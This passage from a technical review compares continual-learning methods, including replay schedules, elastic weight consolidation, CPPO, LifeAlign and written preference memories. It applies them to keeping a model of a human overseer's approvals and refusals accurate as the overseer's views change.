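The method therefore replays often at first and then at longer intervals. It measures time by how far the weights have moved. One "day" is the total movement during the first 24 steps of training on a new task, and the method replays after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 days. Each replay also includes a penalty for moving the weights far from their values at the end of the previous task.

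Feng and colleagues compared schedules with the same total amount of replay:

| Spacing of replay | Average final score | Average loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals grow | 42.5 | 2.8 |
| Intervals stay equal | 40.9 | 3.6 |
| Intervals shrink | 37.2 | 7.8 |

In a separate test, replaying only after the new task was complete led to an average loss of 6.9 points. The results come from one small model and one order of tasks, but they suggest that preventing forgetting early works better than repairing it at the end.

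Timing explains only part of FOREVER's advantage, much of which probably came from the penalty and other parts of the method. Ordinary replay at fixed intervals lost an average of 14.5 points over several task orders on the same set of tasks, while the full method lost 2.9. When Feng and colleagues replayed at fixed intervals but kept the rest of FOREVER, it lost only 5.2 points in the single order they tested.

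An overseer model's updates may be too short for a schedule like this. With 80 new labels, batches of 16 and five passes, training lasts 25 steps, about one of FOREVER's "days", and all of it may happen while the model is forgetting fastest. The simplest precaution is to include some deletion labels from the first batch.

### Replaying the model's own answers

On-Policy Replay trains the model on its own answers to old prompts instead of the original reference answers. After training on one task, the model answers some prompts from earlier tasks again. The method scores these answers and mixes the best ones into training on the next task.

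The idea is that a model's own good answers are already probable under its current weights, so training on them hardly changes the weights. A reference answer may be equally correct but worded differently, and training on it also pushes the model towards that wording. Chen and colleagues build on an earlier result that, for small updates, the rise in error on old tasks is at most roughly

C × the average of KL(new model ‖ old model) over old prompts,

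where C is a constant and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' predicted probabilities differ. If the replayed answers keep the new model close to the old one on these prompts, they also limit forgetting.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the method roughly halved the average loss on earlier tasks:

| Amount of replay | Loss, reference answers | Loss, own answers | Final score, reference answers | Final score, own answers |
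|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3 | 2.3 | 62.6 | 65.5 |
| 2% | 3.9 | 1.7 | 63.7 | 65.6 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 1.4 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.7 | 66.1 | 65.9 |

At 10%, replaying the reference answers gave a slightly higher final score despite more forgetting, so the method helps most when the buffer is small. The quality of the replayed answers also matters. When Chen and colleagues replayed the model's worst answers at 10% instead of its best, the loss rose from 0.7 to 3.5 points, which was larger than the loss with reference answers.

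An overseer model that only predicts "approve" or "refuse" would gain little from this method. If the system keeps only answers that match the recorded label, each kept answer is identical to its label, so the method's only effect is to drop old cases that the model currently gets wrong. Those may be the exceptions that most need replaying. The method could be more useful for a model that writes out the overseer's likely reasons before its prediction, because the same reasons can be worded in many ways.

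A version of the method that needs no labels keeps the answers the model considers most probable, which would be risky when views change. On average, it worked about as well as replaying reference answers, but on one set of arithmetic problems Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.6 with it and 65.0 with reference answers, because confident mistakes passed the filter. An outdated model of the overseer can make the same kind of mistake. If it is still sure that the overseer refuses to share drafts, the filter would select that refusal for training the next version.

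### When the buffer holds stale labels

Replay preserves old judgments whether or not they still hold. Suppose an update brings 20 new labels on drafts, 16 of them approvals, and the developer trains the model on these together with the buffer of 100. If the model gives all drafts the same score and counts each label once, it predicts a 51% approval rate with the random buffer, although the overseer now approves 80%. Stratifying the buffer by topic lowers the prediction to 47% because it adds more old refusals of drafts. If the buffer takes drafts only from after the change, the prediction is 80%.

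The buffer therefore has to distinguish between old labels that are merely rare and old labels that are wrong. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, developed a method for a related problem in image classification. Their networks learn new classes of images over time, while the appearance of the old classes changes. When a known class reappears, Adaptive Memory Realignment (AMR) works as follows:

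1. A fixed, pretrained network processes the stored images of the class and the new ones, and AMR records how uncertain it is about each image.
2. AMR compares the two sets of uncertainties with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.
3. If the gap exceeds a threshold, AMR deletes every stored image of that class and fills the space with new labelled images.
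4. Training continues on the current data and the revised buffer, which still holds the classes that showed no change.

Reservoir sampling would take much longer to clear out the old images. Ashrafee and colleagues estimate that when K classes share the buffer equally, n new images of a class replace only about n/K of its old ones.

In most of their tests, the researchers created the change by applying a severe permutation to the images. The table gives final accuracy with ordinary replay on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. "Full relearning" means retraining on a complete new set of labelled images for the changed classes.

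| | Buffer of 500 | Buffer of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No change in the images | 34.4% | 66.2% |
| Two changes, old buffer kept | 29.3% | 36.1% |
| Two changes, AMR | 49.3% | 65.3% |
| Two changes, full relearning | 46.9% | 63.2% |

AMR did as well as full relearning with far fewer new labels. The changes also reduced accuracy much more with the larger buffer (30 points, compared with 5). Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a large buffer keeps reinforcing outdated examples, whereas a network with a small one has already forgotten much of them. So a bigger buffer, which Feng and colleagues found helpful with unchanging tasks, can be a disadvantage when labels become outdated.

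AMR's gain comes partly from adding new labelled images as well as removing old ones. With the small buffer, it reached a higher accuracy than the same network had when nothing changed. AMR also needs enough buffer space for each class. When 200 classes shared 500 places, accuracy after four changes was 6.2% with AMR and 6.3% without it.

Gradual change was harder to detect. In photographs taken between 2004 and 2014, the uncertainty test detected only about half of the shifts, so the researchers had to switch to a test that compares the network's internal features. With ordinary replay, the shifts lowered accuracy only slightly, from 45.0% to 44.3%, but AMR raised it to 51.5%. Most of that improvement probably came from the new labelled images.

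### Why human judgments differ from images

In these tests, the picture changes but the label stays the same. A cat in an old photograph is still a cat, so a large enough network can learn to recognize cats in both old and new photographs. An overseer who changes their mind gives a different answer to the same case, and no network can predict both answers unless its input includes the date. Stale labels may therefore do more damage in an overseer model than old images do in a classifier.

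AMR's detector wouldn't detect such a change either, because it uses only the images. A request to share a draft looks the same before and after the overseer changes their mind. An overseer model has to detect the change from contradictory answers, for example with the earlier Bayes' rule calculation. If the system clears the buffer after one careless approval, it may discard years of valid refusals.

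The tests also provide little evidence about retention, because in the two longer sequences each artificial change affected every class the network had seen so far. Deleting everything in a class could also discard human judgments that still hold. For example, the overseer may now approve sharing drafts with consultants but still refuse to share them with clients. Ashrafee and colleagues acknowledge that full replacement can similarly discard parts of a class that are still relevant.

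### Dropping, relabelling or dating old labels

The simplest remedy is to drop stale labels from the buffer. This works well for drafts, because 80 newer labels can replace the old ones, but the model loses what the old labels showed about different recipients, as it does with discounting. The system should not drop the old labels for deletions, even if it suspected a change, because it has no newer ones to replace them. It should keep the refusals and ask the overseer.

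Relabelling keeps the old cases but changes the recorded answers. Ashrafee and colleagues describe an earlier method, published by Korycki and Krawczyk in 2021, that compares old examples with the average position of each class to decide whether their class has changed. Ashrafee and colleagues object that the method treats changes as a switch between two labels, like and dislike, which is too simple for images with many classes. An overseer's approvals and refusals are closer to that two-label setting.

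But an overseer's change of view is rarely a complete reversal. If the system turned all 180 old refusals on drafts into approvals, the approval rate in the log would be 94%, well above the current 80%. The overseer never gave those approvals, and would still refuse some of the drafts. Turning old approvals into refusals is less dangerous, but it still invents judgments. It is better to ask the overseer about a relabelled case than to train on the new label.

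Date-marking keeps the old answer and gives the model its date as an input, so an old refusal remains a correct record of what the overseer thought at the time. Son and colleagues found that adding the time step to prompts made no meaningful difference in their tests. A date can even cause harm, as happens in the two-weight model if we add a third feature that is 1 for any case after the change. The training labels are an old refusal of deletion (1, 0, 0), an old refusal of sharing (1, 1, 0) and a new approval of sharing (1, 1, 1). The only weights that fit all three are (−1, 0, 2). A deletion requested today has the features (1, 0, 1) and a score of +1, so the model approves it.

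The model has fitted a change of view about sharing as a change in the overseer's general leniency, and no recent label on deletion contradicts that. The developer can avoid the error by setting the third feature to 1 only for sharing after the change. A deletion today then has the features (1, 0, 0) and keeps its score of −1. The developer can't do this with a large network that receives the date as text, so dropping the contradicted labels is probably safer there.

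The system should drop a label only from replay and keep it in the log. Overseers sometimes return to an earlier view, as Justice Harlan probably did, and the system can then restore the old labels to replay.

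## Limiting which parts of the network change

Replay protects an old judgment by training the network on it again. A developer can instead restrict the update so that training on new labels barely changes certain weights, predictions or parts of the network. These restrictions preserve stale judgments along with valid ones unless the developer adds a way to tell them apart.

### Elastic weight consolidation

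James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017, and researchers still use it as a baseline. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old predictions:

total loss = loss on new labels + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i before the update, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ is the importance of weight i. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

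The importance of weight i is its Fisher information, Fᵢ, which measures how strongly the model's predictions on old cases depend on that weight. For each old case, EWC takes the derivative of the log-probability of an answer with respect to the weight and squares it, then combines these values across cases. A weight that affects none of the old predictions has zero importance and can change freely. For a weighted-sum model with squared errors, Fᵢ is the sum of the squared values of feature i over the old cases.

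In the earlier two-weight example, a deletion has the features (1, 0), sharing has (1, 1), and the old weights (−1, 0) predict refusal for both. Suppose there are 80 new labels, all approvals of sharing, and the loss on each is half the squared error. Based on the 20 deletion labels alone, the two weights have importances of 20 and 0. Adding the 200 old sharing labels, treated here as refusals, raises the importances to 220 and 200.

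| Labels used for importance | λ | Final weights | Score for sharing | Score for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 deletions | any positive value | (−1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| 20 deletions, 200 old sharing | 1 | (−0.59, 0.45) | −0.13 | −0.59 |
| 20 deletions, 200 old sharing | 0.1 | (−0.16, 0.93) | 0.77 | −0.16 |
| 20 deletions, 200 old sharing | close to 0 | (−0.05, 1.05) | 1 | −0.05 |

Computing importance from the deletion labels alone leaves the second weight free to move, and training finds the correct scores. Including the old sharing labels makes the penalty protect the outdated refusal to share. At λ = 1, the model still refuses sharing and is also less firm about deletion. Lowering λ lets it learn to approve sharing but nearly erases its refusal to delete, so no value of λ gives both correct scores.

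Part of this damage occurs because EWC stores one importance value per weight and ignores combinations of weights. It does this because a full table covering every pair would need a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. In the two-weight model, the full table would keep deletion at −1. The stale labels would still do harm, because sharing would end up at −0.43, the average of 200 refusals and 80 approvals.

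The system should therefore compute importance only from labels it still treats as valid. It should also recompute importance from the log at each update, because a stored total doesn't show how much each label contributed. If the overseer later reverses their view on deletions, the system can leave those 20 labels out.

Even with the right labels, EWC may give rare judgments too little protection. Importance grows with the number of labels, so 700 purchases can far outweigh 20 deletions. It also shrinks as predictions become more confident, because each label in a yes-or-no model contributes p(1 − p), where p is the predicted approval. Suppose deletions have their own score of −3, or about 5% approval. If training raised that score to 1, the error on the 20 labels would grow by about 25, but EWC's penalty with λ = 1 would be only about 7. A developer can give deletions extra importance to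 compensate, then check the predictions directly.

### A test on a reward model

*CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test to an overseer model. A reward model was trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, first posts about relationships, then posts on other topics such as books, travel and cooking. The second stage compared ordinary training with Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), a penalty that resembles EWC but measures a weight's importance by how much the model's output changes when that weight changes.

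| | Accuracy on relationship posts | Accuracy on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 74.4% | – |
| After the second stage, no penalty | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| After the second stage, with MAS | 72.0% | 74.8% |

The penalty prevented about half of the forgetting with almost no loss of performance on the new topics. However, the first stage had more than 52,000 training comparisons, and the preferences came from many people. The second stage added topics without reversing any earlier preference, so protecting everything the model had learned was right in this test.

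### Penalizing changed predictions

A developer can also penalize changes in what the network predicts, whichever weights cause them. The loss becomes

loss on new labels + λ Σ KL(old prediction ‖ new prediction),

where the sum runs over a chosen set of reference cases. In the two-weight model, a similar penalty on changes to the deletion score leads to (−1, 2), the right answer. If the reference set also includes sharing, the penalty resists the overseer's change of view.

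The reference cases don't need labels. A developer could write 200 differently worded deletion requests and penalize any change in the model's predictions on them. This reduces the risk that the network memorizes 20 replayed requests and then approves one that is worded differently. But it also preserves any mistakes the old model makes on those requests, so someone should check its predictions first.

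The choice of cases matters more here than in ordinary continual learning. Learning without Forgetting trains the updated model to preserve the old model's predictions on the new training cases. For an overseer model whose new labels all concern drafts, those predictions would be the stale refusals.

### CPPO, COPR and LifeAlign

Three methods adapt such restrictions to language models that learn from human preferences in stages. They train the model that produces the answers, not an overseer model, which only predicts a verdict. Their main tests add new topics or tasks but never reverse a preference from an earlier stage.

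CPPO builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that trains a language model to score well on a reward model. It adds a penalty on the squared change in the log-probability of each answer, and it varies both the penalty and the strength of learning from one answer to the next:

- If an answer is probable and scores well, CPPO strengthens both learning and the penalty.
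- If an answer is probable but scores badly, or improbable but scores well, it strengthens learning and weakens the penalty.
- If an answer is improbable and scores badly, it weakens both.

In principle, CPPO suits changing views, because it stops protecting an old answer once the reward model has been updated to score that answer badly. For an agent that follows one overseer, the overseer model would serve as the reward model, so CPPO depends on the updating problem already being solved. Its derivation also assumes that the old and new reward models give about the same scores on old cases, which rules out cases where the overseer has reversed a judgment.

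Zhang and colleagues tested CPPO on the same two groups of Reddit posts, scoring the summaries with a larger reward model trained on all the preferences. After the second stage, the score on relationship posts had fallen by 0.080 with ordinary PPO and by 0.040 with PPO plus EWC, but had risen by 0.161 with the learned version of CPPO. The larger reward model scored CPPO's summaries above those written by people (3.21 against 2.90). Human raters, using a different scale, scored CPPO's summaries slightly below the human-written ones (4.73 against 4.90) but above PPO's (4.37).

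Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, constrain the relative probabilities of several answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, COPR calculates a target share for every ranked answer:

target share ∝ old probability × exp(advantage/β).

The advantage is a bounded number that rises with the answer's rank, and β controls how far one stage can shift the shares. COPR also stores samples from earlier stages with their old target shares, so it still uses some replay. If the error on an earlier stage's samples rises above its starting level while COPR learns new preferences, COPR raises the weight of the old targets until the error comes back down.

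If a stored sample records a judgment the person no longer holds, the model can't match both the old target and the new one for the same case. The weight of the old target would keep rising for as long as the conflict lasted, so the system would have to remove such samples before training.

COPR's main test had three tasks: answering questions, summarizing Reddit posts and continuing film reviews. COPR's average final score was 0.778 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.758 for direct preference optimization with 5% replay. COPR lost an average of 0.019 on earlier tasks. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the constraint with ordinary replay, the loss was 0.025, and without either it was 0.056. Supervised training with EWC lost only 0.013, but its average final score was lower, at 0.736.

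*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that limits updates in two ways. First, it reduces the training weight of preferences that the model already predicts well. If the model gives the recorded preference a probability p, the method multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)², which is 0.81 at p = 0.1 but only 0.0025 at p = 0.95. A new label that contradicts the model's current prediction therefore has a strong effect. But an outdated label in the replay buffer also has a strong effect once the model has learned the new judgment, because the method treats the old one as something the model has forgotten.

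The second restriction applies after training on each task. LifeAlign splits the change in the weights into a part that overlaps with changes from earlier tasks and a part at right angles to them. It halves the first part and keeps the second in full. Suppose the only earlier update on record taught the two-weight model to refuse sharing by moving its weights along the direction (1, 1). If the model then learns to approve sharing, using new labels alone, its weights move back along the same line, from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). LifeAlign would halve this move and stop at (−0.5, 0.5), where the score for sharing is 0.

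Li and colleagues tested LifeAlign on six tasks that covered instructions, helpfulness, harmlessness, safety and factual accuracy. Each figure below is an average of two measures of overlap with reference answers and a score from a language model acting as judge.

| Method | Average change on earlier tasks | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Training on each task in turn | −13.4 | 22.3 |
| EWC | −8.8 | 26.1 |
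| CPPO | −8.4 | 25.9 |
| Replay | −4.5 | 32.2 |
| LifeAlign | +0.9 | 37.7 |
| Training on all tasks together | – | 38.0 |

LifeAlign also uses replay, so its result doesn't show that a restriction can replace old labels. Most of the improvement over replay came from halving the overlapping changes. Without either restriction, the judge's scores on earlier tasks fell by 7.0 points, compared with 4.5 with only the modified loss and 0.01 with only the halving. However, the test included no reversals, and the halving is the step that would most obstruct one.

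### Separate modules for separate regions

Another way to limit what an update changes is to freeze the main network and train small additions to it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a LoRA module of rank 8 has 16,000 trainable weights instead of a million. But a single module can still affect every prediction, so training it on drafts can change predictions about deletions.

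Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *RAIE*, give each region of preferences its own module. Their method is for recommender systems:

1. The frozen network turns short stretches of users' histories into lists of numbers, and a clustering method groups similar ones into regions.
2. When new activity arrives, RAIE compares it with the centre of each region. If one region clearly matches best, RAIE moves that region's centre slightly towards the new activity. If the best match is less clear, RAIE may also enlarge the region. Activity that matches no region well enough waits until there is enough of it to form new regions.
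3. RAIE trains each region's module on old and new data from that region.
4. To make a prediction, it finds the nearest region and switches on only that region's module.

The table shows how often a recommender based on a language model included the film a user chose next in its top ten recommendations. The data come from MovieLens, a film-rating site.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
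| No update | 23.9% | 3.6% |
| One LoRA module | 11.1% | 8.8% |
| One LoRA module with replay | 26.8% | 8.9% |
| RAIE | 27.7% | 9.4% |

RAIE scored much higher than a single module on the earlier period, but most of that difference came from replay. With one other recommender, RAIE scored lower on the earlier MovieLens period (6.9%) than a method that retrains on mistaken predictions (9.8%). The earlier-period scores also aren't quite retention accuracy, because they count correct predictions of a user's old choices even if the user's taste has since changed.

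Separate modules give an overseer model a guarantee that EWC doesn't. If deletions have their own module and the main network stays frozen, training the drafts module can't change any prediction that uses the deletions module. The guarantee depends on sending each case to the right module. A request to "tidy up the shared folder" might go to a module for routine maintenance, which was never trained on a refusal to delete anything. If the region boundaries shift, requests that used to reach the right module could also go to the wrong one.

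Forgetting can still happen within a region. If the overseer now approves sharing drafts with consultants but not with clients, the single module for drafts has to learn that distinction. RAIE wouldn't detect the change of view, because it assigns cases by similarity and mixes old data back into training whether or not it is stale. Its regions also pool data from thousands of users, whereas a module trained on only 20 labels about deletion could easily memorize them, so a small overseer model may need to share one module among several rarely asked topics.

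### Learning from a user's replies

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had a language model learn several preferences in turn without replaying the earlier ones. Their method uses the user's next message as feedback. After answering, the model calculates the probability of each word (strictly, each token) in its answer again, this time with the user's reply included in the prompt. The training signal for a word is

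log(probability with the reply/probability without it).

Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. The model gives the extra words a lower probability after seeing the complaint than before, so training discourages them. If the user's reply is unrelated to the model's answer, the two probabilities are nearly equal and training changes little.

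In one test, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, learned three preferences in turn, over 500 interactions each: avoid emojis, leave out filler praise, and answer directly with less formatting. The simulated user commented only on the current preference, yet the model kept the earlier ones as it learned the others. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the simulated user switched after 250 interactions from wanting concise, casual answers to wanting detailed, professional ones, and the model quickly reversed its style.

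These tests show that a model can keep preferences and that it can reverse them, but not that it can keep some while reversing others. The three preferences in the first test all favour plainer answers, so learning one may have reinforced the others. The second test changed the user's whole style. A harder test would have the user start to like emojis while still disliking filler praise. Preferences about emojis and filler also apply to almost any answer, but other judgments come up only with certain requests. For example, a run of requests about drafts gives a model no occasion to refuse a deletion.

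Claude Haiku 4.5, another language model, played the user in the first test and also judged the results. More importantly for this purpose, the method trains the acting model and does not produce a predictor of the person's judgments. The agent might behave as the overseer wishes, but the system would have no separate estimate of approval to use in deciding when to ask.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

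Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, argue that the way a model learns matters more than any added protection against forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement fine-tuning trains it on rewards for answers it produces itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. With supervised training, accuracy fell by an average of 10.4 points from each task's best level, compared with 2.3 points with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement method. On MMMU, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, the original model scored 52.1%, the supervised model 40.1% and the reinforcement model 54.2%.

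The comparison wasn't even, because the supervised training used a learning rate ten times higher (0.00001 against 0.000001). The reinforcement model also learned less on some tasks, finishing at 41.3% on questions about pathology images, where the supervised model reached 62.2%. Learning less can't explain the whole difference between the models, since the supervised model ended at 76.1% on the first task, below the 90.5% it scored before any training. But on geometry, supervised training on all seven tasks together also cut accuracy, from 37.7% to 18.1%, so the order of the tasks can't be the only cause of such losses.

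Later results are mixed. Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on answers from logged conversations, using the same learning rate as for their own method. Fine-tuning lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, from 58.1% to 51.2%, while their method left it at 58.0%. But the logged answers came from older and often weaker models, so the drop may be due to poor training data.

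Chen and colleagues' 2026 replay study used only supervised training, and replaying a few of the model's own answers still prevented most of the forgetting. This suggests that low forgetting depends less on using reinforcement learning than on training with answers the model would already give. Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In the CPPO tests, a model trained with ordinary PPO got worse on the earlier Reddit posts.

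The dispute matters less for an overseer model trained on approvals and refusals, because the model has only two possible answers and each label shows which one is right. If the model gives the correct answer probability p, supervised training changes that answer's score in proportion to 1 − p. Basic reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, changes it on average in proportion to p(1 − p).

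That second quantity is also the variance of the reward, which Lai and colleagues consider the source of reinforcement learning's stability. It makes a confident but outdated judgment very hard to correct. If the model predicts a 5% chance of approval and the overseer now approves, the supervised update is 0.95 and the reinforcement update is 0.0475, twenty times smaller. GRPO compares several sampled answers and learns nothing when they all earn the same reward. With eight samples, there is a 66% chance that all are refusals, in which case the overseer's new approval has no effect.

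Supervised training on the labels is therefore the better choice for a simple predictor, combined with replay or a penalty to protect the judgments that still hold. Reinforcement learning could be useful for a model that writes out the overseer's likely reasons before its verdict, because it can reward the verdict without prescribing the wording of the reasons. The model would probably still need some supervised training after the overseer reverses a judgment, so that it produces the new verdict often enough to be rewarded for it.

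## Keeping judgments in a written memory outside the network

Replay, penalties and separate modules all store judgments in weights. A system can instead leave a language model's weights fixed and store the judgments as text. It writes each judgment, or a summary of several, as a dated entry. When the agent proposes an action, the system puts the relevant entries into the prompt, and the language model predicts the overseer's answer from them. Before the overseer's view on drafts changed, the memory for the 1,000-label log might have held these two entries, among others:

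- Sharing drafts outside the company: refused 180 of 200 requests.
- Deleting records: refused 20 of 20 requests, with the date of the last one.

New labels on drafts don't change the deletion entry, no matter how many are added, because no training takes place, and this eliminates catastrophic forgetting. The overseer can also read and correct the entries, which isn't practical with weights.

The system may instead miss an entry it needs, retrieve one that is out of date, or apply one to cases it was never about. A program that rewrites entries to keep the memory short can also lose a judgment.

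### Ask, act, correct

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, describe a written memory that an agent builds up as it works. They call the method PAHF, after the paper's title. Each task has three steps:

1. The agent searches its notes on the user. If the request is ambiguous and no note helps, it asks a question and stores the answer.
2. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
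3. If the action was wrong, the user corrects it. A language model checks whether the correction contains anything personal and condenses it into a short note. If the new note closely resembles an existing one, the language model merges the two, and the merged text replaces the old one. Otherwise the system adds a new note.

The merging step can undo the protection a written memory offers. "Refuses to delete records" and "approves deleting duplicate files" are similar sentences, so the system may merge them, and the refusal is lost unless the language model includes it in the summary.

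### Why feedback after the action matters

Liang and colleagues prove that asking the user before acting isn't enough when preferences change. Suppose a user's preferences switch at most K times over T decisions. An agent that never learns from feedback after acting makes a number of errors proportional to T, while one that corrects its memory at the first error after each switch makes at most K.

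The first result covers a case with two possible actions, where the correct action switches once and the switch is equally likely to come at any of T steps. Nothing the agent observes depends on the switch, so its choices can't either. At step t, the old action is wrong with probability t/T and the new one with probability 1 − t/T. The best plan is to keep the old action for the first half of the steps and then change to the new one. An agent following this plan makes about T/4 errors on average, or 250 in 1,000 decisions, whereas an agent with feedback makes one.

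The proof assumes that the agent sees nothing ambiguous and therefore never asks. But halfway through, the agent's chance of being wrong is 50%, which makes the decision ambiguous by the paper's definition. An agent that accounted for this uncertainty could ask again on a schedule, like the one based on growing variance, and detect the switch without first making a mistake. This matters for deletions because feedback after the action comes too late.

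The second result assumes that one correction reveals the right action, and that the corrected memory then works until the next switch. When there are only two possible answers, a correction does reveal the other one, but the correction may be noise. Suppose an overseer's view never changes, 10% of their answers differ from it, and the system rewrites its note after every contradiction. The note always matches the latest answer, so it is wrong about 100 times in 1,000 decisions, and errors grow in proportion to time again. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF doesn't handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

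In the shopping tests, the simulated user objected even when the agent wrongly bought nothing. But real overseers seldom notice when an agent fails to act, so they rarely correct outdated refusals.

### What the four-phase tests measured

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on simulated users in two settings, each with four phases. In one, a robot fetched or put away household items for 40 users, with 30 tasks per user per phase. In the other, an agent shopped for 20 users, with 45 tasks per user per phase. The agents learned each user's preferences with feedback in phase 1, then took a test without feedback in phase 2. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again in phase 3, and gave a second test in phase 4.

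| Success rate | Robot, phase 2 | Robot, phase 4 | Shopping, phase 2 | Shopping, phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After the change, the robot that could only ask questions beforehand did worse than one with no memory, because it relied on its notes and had almost stopped asking. Corrections accounted for most of the improvement in both settings. With the robot, adding questions made no clear difference in phase 4 (68.8% against 68.3%, with margins of error above one point), though questions did reduce errors while the agents were first learning about their users.

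These tests don't show whether unchanged preferences survived. Liang and colleagues systematically inverted the robot users' preferences and reshuffled the shoppers' preferences for every product feature. They report no separate score for preferences that happened to stay the same. Phase 3 also repeated the requests from phase 1, so the agents could relearn everything. The tests included no judgment that rarely comes up, like the one on deletions.

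### Tea only when sleepy

The paper illustrates PAHF with a user called Kate. On the first day, the agent asks what she likes to drink and notes "Coke". On the second day, Kate is sleepy and the agent brings Coke, but she replies that she prefers tea when sleepy. On the third day, the agent brings tea, but Kate now prefers coffee.

Kate's two answers are consistent, but the second shows that the note on Coke was too broad. It should say that she prefers Coke in general but tea when sleepy. PAHF's instructions tell the language model to check whether the user has changed an earlier preference, and to count a statement like "I like X when tired" as an addition, not a change.

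The repair was easy because Kate gave her reason. If she had only said "tea, please", the agent could not have told whether she wanted tea on sleepy days, in the afternoons or from then on. Her third answer, "I prefer coffee now", is harder to record because it could replace the tea, the Coke or both. A correction can show the right action for one case without showing when the memory entry should apply.

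Rewriting can also change the scope of a judgment. In one of the paper's examples, the summary that the agent receives first describes herbal tea as a user's favourite *morning* drink. After a correction, it describes coffee as the user's favourite drink, without limiting this to mornings.

In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents apply a note too widely. They simulated four users with preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as when it should ask before acting. Some preferences differed between work and personal life. Each user had 99 sessions over four months, during which five preferences changed. The table compares an agent that reads a whole file of notes with one that has no memory. Scores are averages over four language models.

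| | File of notes | No memory |
|---|---|---|
| Right setting at the end | 59.2% | 49.6% |
| Right both before and after a change | 25.4% | 11.2% |
| Right both at work and in personal life, where the two differ | 14.4% | 21.8% |

The notes helped the agents follow changes but made them worse at keeping the two contexts apart. In about 27% of the cases where the contexts differed, the agents used one context's setting in both. For example, one user asked for one task at a time in a personal session. The memory stored this as a general rule, and agents built on three of the four language models then followed it in work sessions in every run.

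Three systems that searched for relevant notes instead of reading the whole file scored about 50%, no better than having no memory. The searches mostly returned the topics of earlier sessions. A usable preference appeared in only 7 of 334 sampled prompts, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. But agents given the correct preference directly in the prompt chose the right setting almost every time.

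For an overseer model, each entry should include the recipient, the kind of data and any condition the overseer gave. *PairPref* (2026) describes a way to check such limits by varying only the situation while keeping the preference and the request the same.

### How often models choose the old preference

Even a complete record doesn't guarantee that a model will use the newest judgment. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, tested this with histories in which they knew every change. Real conversations seldom show when or why a preference changed, so they worked in the other direction:

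1. A program creates a simulated user whose preferences are linked, so that a new job can affect several of them.
2. Life events occur, and each has a 15% chance of changing between two and five connected preferences. The program records every change and its cause.
3. Language models write six months of conversations from these records. The user mentions the event, but that conversation doesn't state the new preference.
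4. A later question offers five replies, each suited to a different preference. Only one suits the user's current preference.

For example, a user who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice. If she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, a Socratic reply would suit a preference she no longer has.

If a preference has changed and the history contains its earlier value, one of the four wrong replies matches that value. A model that has retained nothing about the user should spread its errors evenly over the four wrong replies, so 25% of its errors should match the old preference. A higher share suggests that the model retained the old preference and failed to update it.

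All 25 models in the main test chose the old preference in more than 25% of their errors, with an average of 29.2% and a high of 37.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, 52.8%, and chose the old preference in 31.1% of its errors. Ten models had accuracy below the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the history.

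Outdated preferences explain only part of the difficulty. The 29.2% average isn't far above 25%, and accuracy was only 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The effect was stronger in shorter histories where a preference was tested within two weeks of its last mention, with 47.7% of errors matching the old preference.

A further test used two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions. The models received only the conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later mention of the new preference. Their accuracy was 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. When the models instead took notes on these conversations, with instructions to record changes, and then answered from the notes, accuracy fell to 21.5% and 42.0%.

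Searching the history also lowered accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 52.1% of the questions about changed preferences correctly with the full history, but only 40% to 43% with ten turns selected by a search. A search can miss relevant turns because, for example, a conversation about a new job rarely contains the words of a later question about conversational style. A single overseer's log is small enough to fit in the prompt, so the system doesn't need to search it. A thousand entries of 50 words each come to 50,000 words, well below the average history in these tests.

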